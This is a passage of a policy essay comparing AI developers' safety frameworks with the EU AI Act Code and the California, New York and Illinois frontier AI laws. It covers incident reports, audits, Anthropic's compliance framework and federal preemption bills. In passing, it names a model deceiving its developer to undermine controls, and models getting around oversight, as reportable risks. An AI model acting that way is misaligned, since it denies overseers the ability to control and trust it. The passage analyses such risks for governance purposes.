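SaferAI gives companies credit for having a provision, regardless of how well it works. A company could score well even if it set thresholds too high to catch dangerous models in time, or hired auditors who lack the necessary expertise. Letter grades have the advantage of letting the institute's reviewers judge quality, but these reviewers also have to rely mostly on what companies say about themselves.

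### What the companies said and did

Mistral, which got the lowest overall score, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can add the safety controls they need. The company argued that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that power.

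This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, since a company can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. It does less to explain Mistral's two Fs, because Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish model weights and both got a D- for frameworks. Mistral had signed a commitment at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and still hadn't done so. Outsiders can study an open model more easily, but if they find it's dangerous, the developer can't take back the copies.

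Z.ai responded more directly to the charge that companies have no plan. It said in the survey that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. This resembles the incrementalist argument for leaving the upper levels of a framework open, but Z.ai has no published framework that would require it to stop in the meantime.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after employees had been using it widely for some time.

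Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that the response rate showed they cared. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, so participation has not grown since then. Companies may respond because they value safety or because they want a better grade, and the institute hopes to use the second motive. In its summary of the 2026 edition, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset the rewards for putting profit before safety.

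That pressure is likely to work best on what companies already know how to do. On its website, the institute lists changes that it thinks could raise scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. Both companies could follow this advice within a year, get better grades for their frameworks and governance, and still have no published method for aligning a superintelligent system.

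## Laws that require developers to publish a safety framework

In 2023, defenders of the first frameworks expected voluntary policies to become models for binding rules, and California's SB 53 largely confirms that expectation. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

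The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this, starting with a written framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta declined.

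| Regime | When it applies | Which developers it covers | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Those with models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ training operations | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions; European Commission oversight | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
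| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁶ training operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | No required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | No required audit; a new state office can write further rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

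The figures for the Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. All the American fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that must publish a framework, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The EU's 3% fine equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of that size or larger.

The three states require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, which are nearly identical in each state. They include the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the change may weaken the framework. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise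 to stop would have been lawful under this rule, since the company gave its reasons.

### What developers must say about the highest tier, stopping and alignment

| Regime | Must the developer say what it will do at its highest tier? | Must it stop if the risk is unacceptable, and who judges? | Must it explain how it will achieve alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, in outline, for every tier it defines | Yes under the Code; the developer judges first, and the Commission can intervene | No, but it must assess and reduce the risk of losing control |
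| California | It must describe its approach to safeguards, without a set level of detail | No general duty; it must follow any pause condition in its own framework | No |
| New York | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California | No |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California; an auditor checks compliance | No |

The EU does the most to address missing safeguards at the top level of a framework. Under the Code, a developer must define at least one tier of risk that its model hasn't reached, estimate when the model will reach it, and describe at a high level the safeguards each tier would need. Larkspur, the invented company with no safeguards for its Strategist level, would fall short of this requirement. Anthropic had made a similar promise, to define the next level's evaluations, but withdrew it in March 2025. Outsiders may still not learn much from a "high-level" description,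 and the developer still chooses where its last tier lies.

The Code also contains a pause condition: signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, so a developer with a generous view of acceptable risk would rarely have to stop, but it must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and identify foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Anthropic's August risk report lacked a similar commitment to stop if the company made a particular finding. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or recall it. This gives an outsider the final decision on models in the European market, though it is less clear how far that power extends to models that a company uses only internally.

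The American laws have no equivalent. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but they don't have to meet any particular standard. If Larkspur had written "halt until we have specified safeguards" in its empty cell, California could fine it for continuing, but with the cell blank there would be no such promise to enforce.

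Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the later law as "much narrower" and its approach as "very light-touch". The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but the governor negotiated an amendment that replaced the whole article and removed the ban. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to today's figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

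Both states turned voluntary frameworks into law, but the final laws left out the rule that would have compelled a developer to stop. This matters for the incrementalist defence because competition puts pressure on developers to break voluntary promises to stop, and a law that covers every large developer is the obvious remedy.

All four regimes treat misalignment only as a risk to manage. The EU's Code lists it as a possible cause of losing control, and the states require developers to address the risk that models get around oversight during internal use. A developer can meet these duties with monitoring and containment. None of the regimes requires it to explain how it will align its models or to check that it has succeeded.

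### Incident reports and audits

The states will get some evidence of alignment failures after they happen. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine the controls on it, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

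The definition is narrow, though. Most of the other incidents involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, would count only if the agents had also deceived their own developer in the specified way. Regulators would often learn more from reports of near misses than from reports of disasters already covered in the news.

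Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public won't see these summaries, but officials can learn from them about unreleased models, which pose much of the risk from automated research.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer then publishes the report within 30 days, and may redact both the published copy and the one it sends to the state.

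This is stronger than the arrangement under which METR examined Anthropic's pace, because the developer can't decline to be audited. But under both, readers may not see the evidence that persuaded the auditor.

The audit's scope is a bigger limitation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit checks compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This is a significant step that critics had asked for since 2023. But an auditor at Larkspur would mainly confirm that the company ran its 40 simulated break-ins and acted on the alert. Larkspur would still largely decide for itself whether the alert should have been at 20 or at 10, and whether the safeguards were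 good enough.

The audits also start late. Legislators moved the date from 2027 to 2028, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. If Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace that METR estimated, it will make as much progress in the 13 months from December 2026 to January 2028 as it would have made in about 26 months at its old pace.

Until then, states will have to rely on other ways of catching violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no such provisions.

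### Anthropic's two documents

A law that makes companies obey their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will halt" risks a fine if it continues, and it can greatly reduce that risk by writing "we may consider halting" instead.

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that differ from it or go further. One such document is its "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who challenged the company in October, called this framework a weaker alternative to the policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". He also said Anthropic was the first company to create one.

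Anthropic has one good reason to keep its own policy separate from the document it publishes under SB 53. The policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 starts at 50 serious casualties, so a single document would have to use two definitions of catastrophe or stretch one of them. But this doesn't explain why the legally binding document commits Anthropic to less, since Anthropic could have included its commitments on internal use in both.

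Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of his reply. He has a point, because a company that could be sued over every sentence of an ambitious policy would probably write a more cautious one, and the public would learn less about what it thinks safety requires. But SB 53 already lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Keeping a promise out of the legal document therefore mostly lets Anthropic break it without being fined.

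Anthropic's highest threshold concerns AI that speeds up its own research, most of which happens inside the company. If Calvin describes the document correctly, Anthropic's plans to log and analyse all critical development work would be voluntary at that threshold, where they matter most.

SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policy. It forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic would risk violating the law if it claimed to be following its policy while knowingly ignoring it. It could still announce that it was dropping a commitment, as it did in February.

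### Gaps that became law

The incrementalists were right that governments would build on company practice. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, whereas xAI could quietly drop its draft thresholds in 2025. Reporting serious incidents is now legally required, and Illinois requires outside review, which used to be voluntary. These requirements apply to companies that never wanted a framework as well as those that wrote the first ones.

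The American laws mostly reproduce the main gaps that critics identify in company frameworks. Their ten topics largely match the nine headings under which METR compared company policies, and neither list includes how a developer will achieve alignment. The omission is unsurprising, since legislators started from documents that don't cover it. The EU has partly filled two gaps with its rules on tiers not yet reached and on unacceptable risk. It has also given a public authority the power to disagree with the developer.

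A defender of these laws could fairly say that lawmakers can't require an alignment method that nobody has invented. But lawmakers could have required developers to stop without knowing how to make a dangerous model safe, and the two abandoned bans show that they knew how to write such a rule.

### Federal bills that could override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding these statutes. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House later proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but neither is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Political pressure has still had some effect. A similar framework bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast,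 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The most important federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would bar states from adding significant duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In those areas, the incrementalist prediction has come true. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stay in force.

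Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Thezvi didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but replied that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. He added that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases. That power would provide what the state laws lack, as long as the bar for using it isn't too high.

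Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for Trahan's approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. No state law specifically addresses that danger, and Anthropic has already declared it has reached its own threshold for it. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether the auditors could reject a company's plan or only check that the company had followed it.
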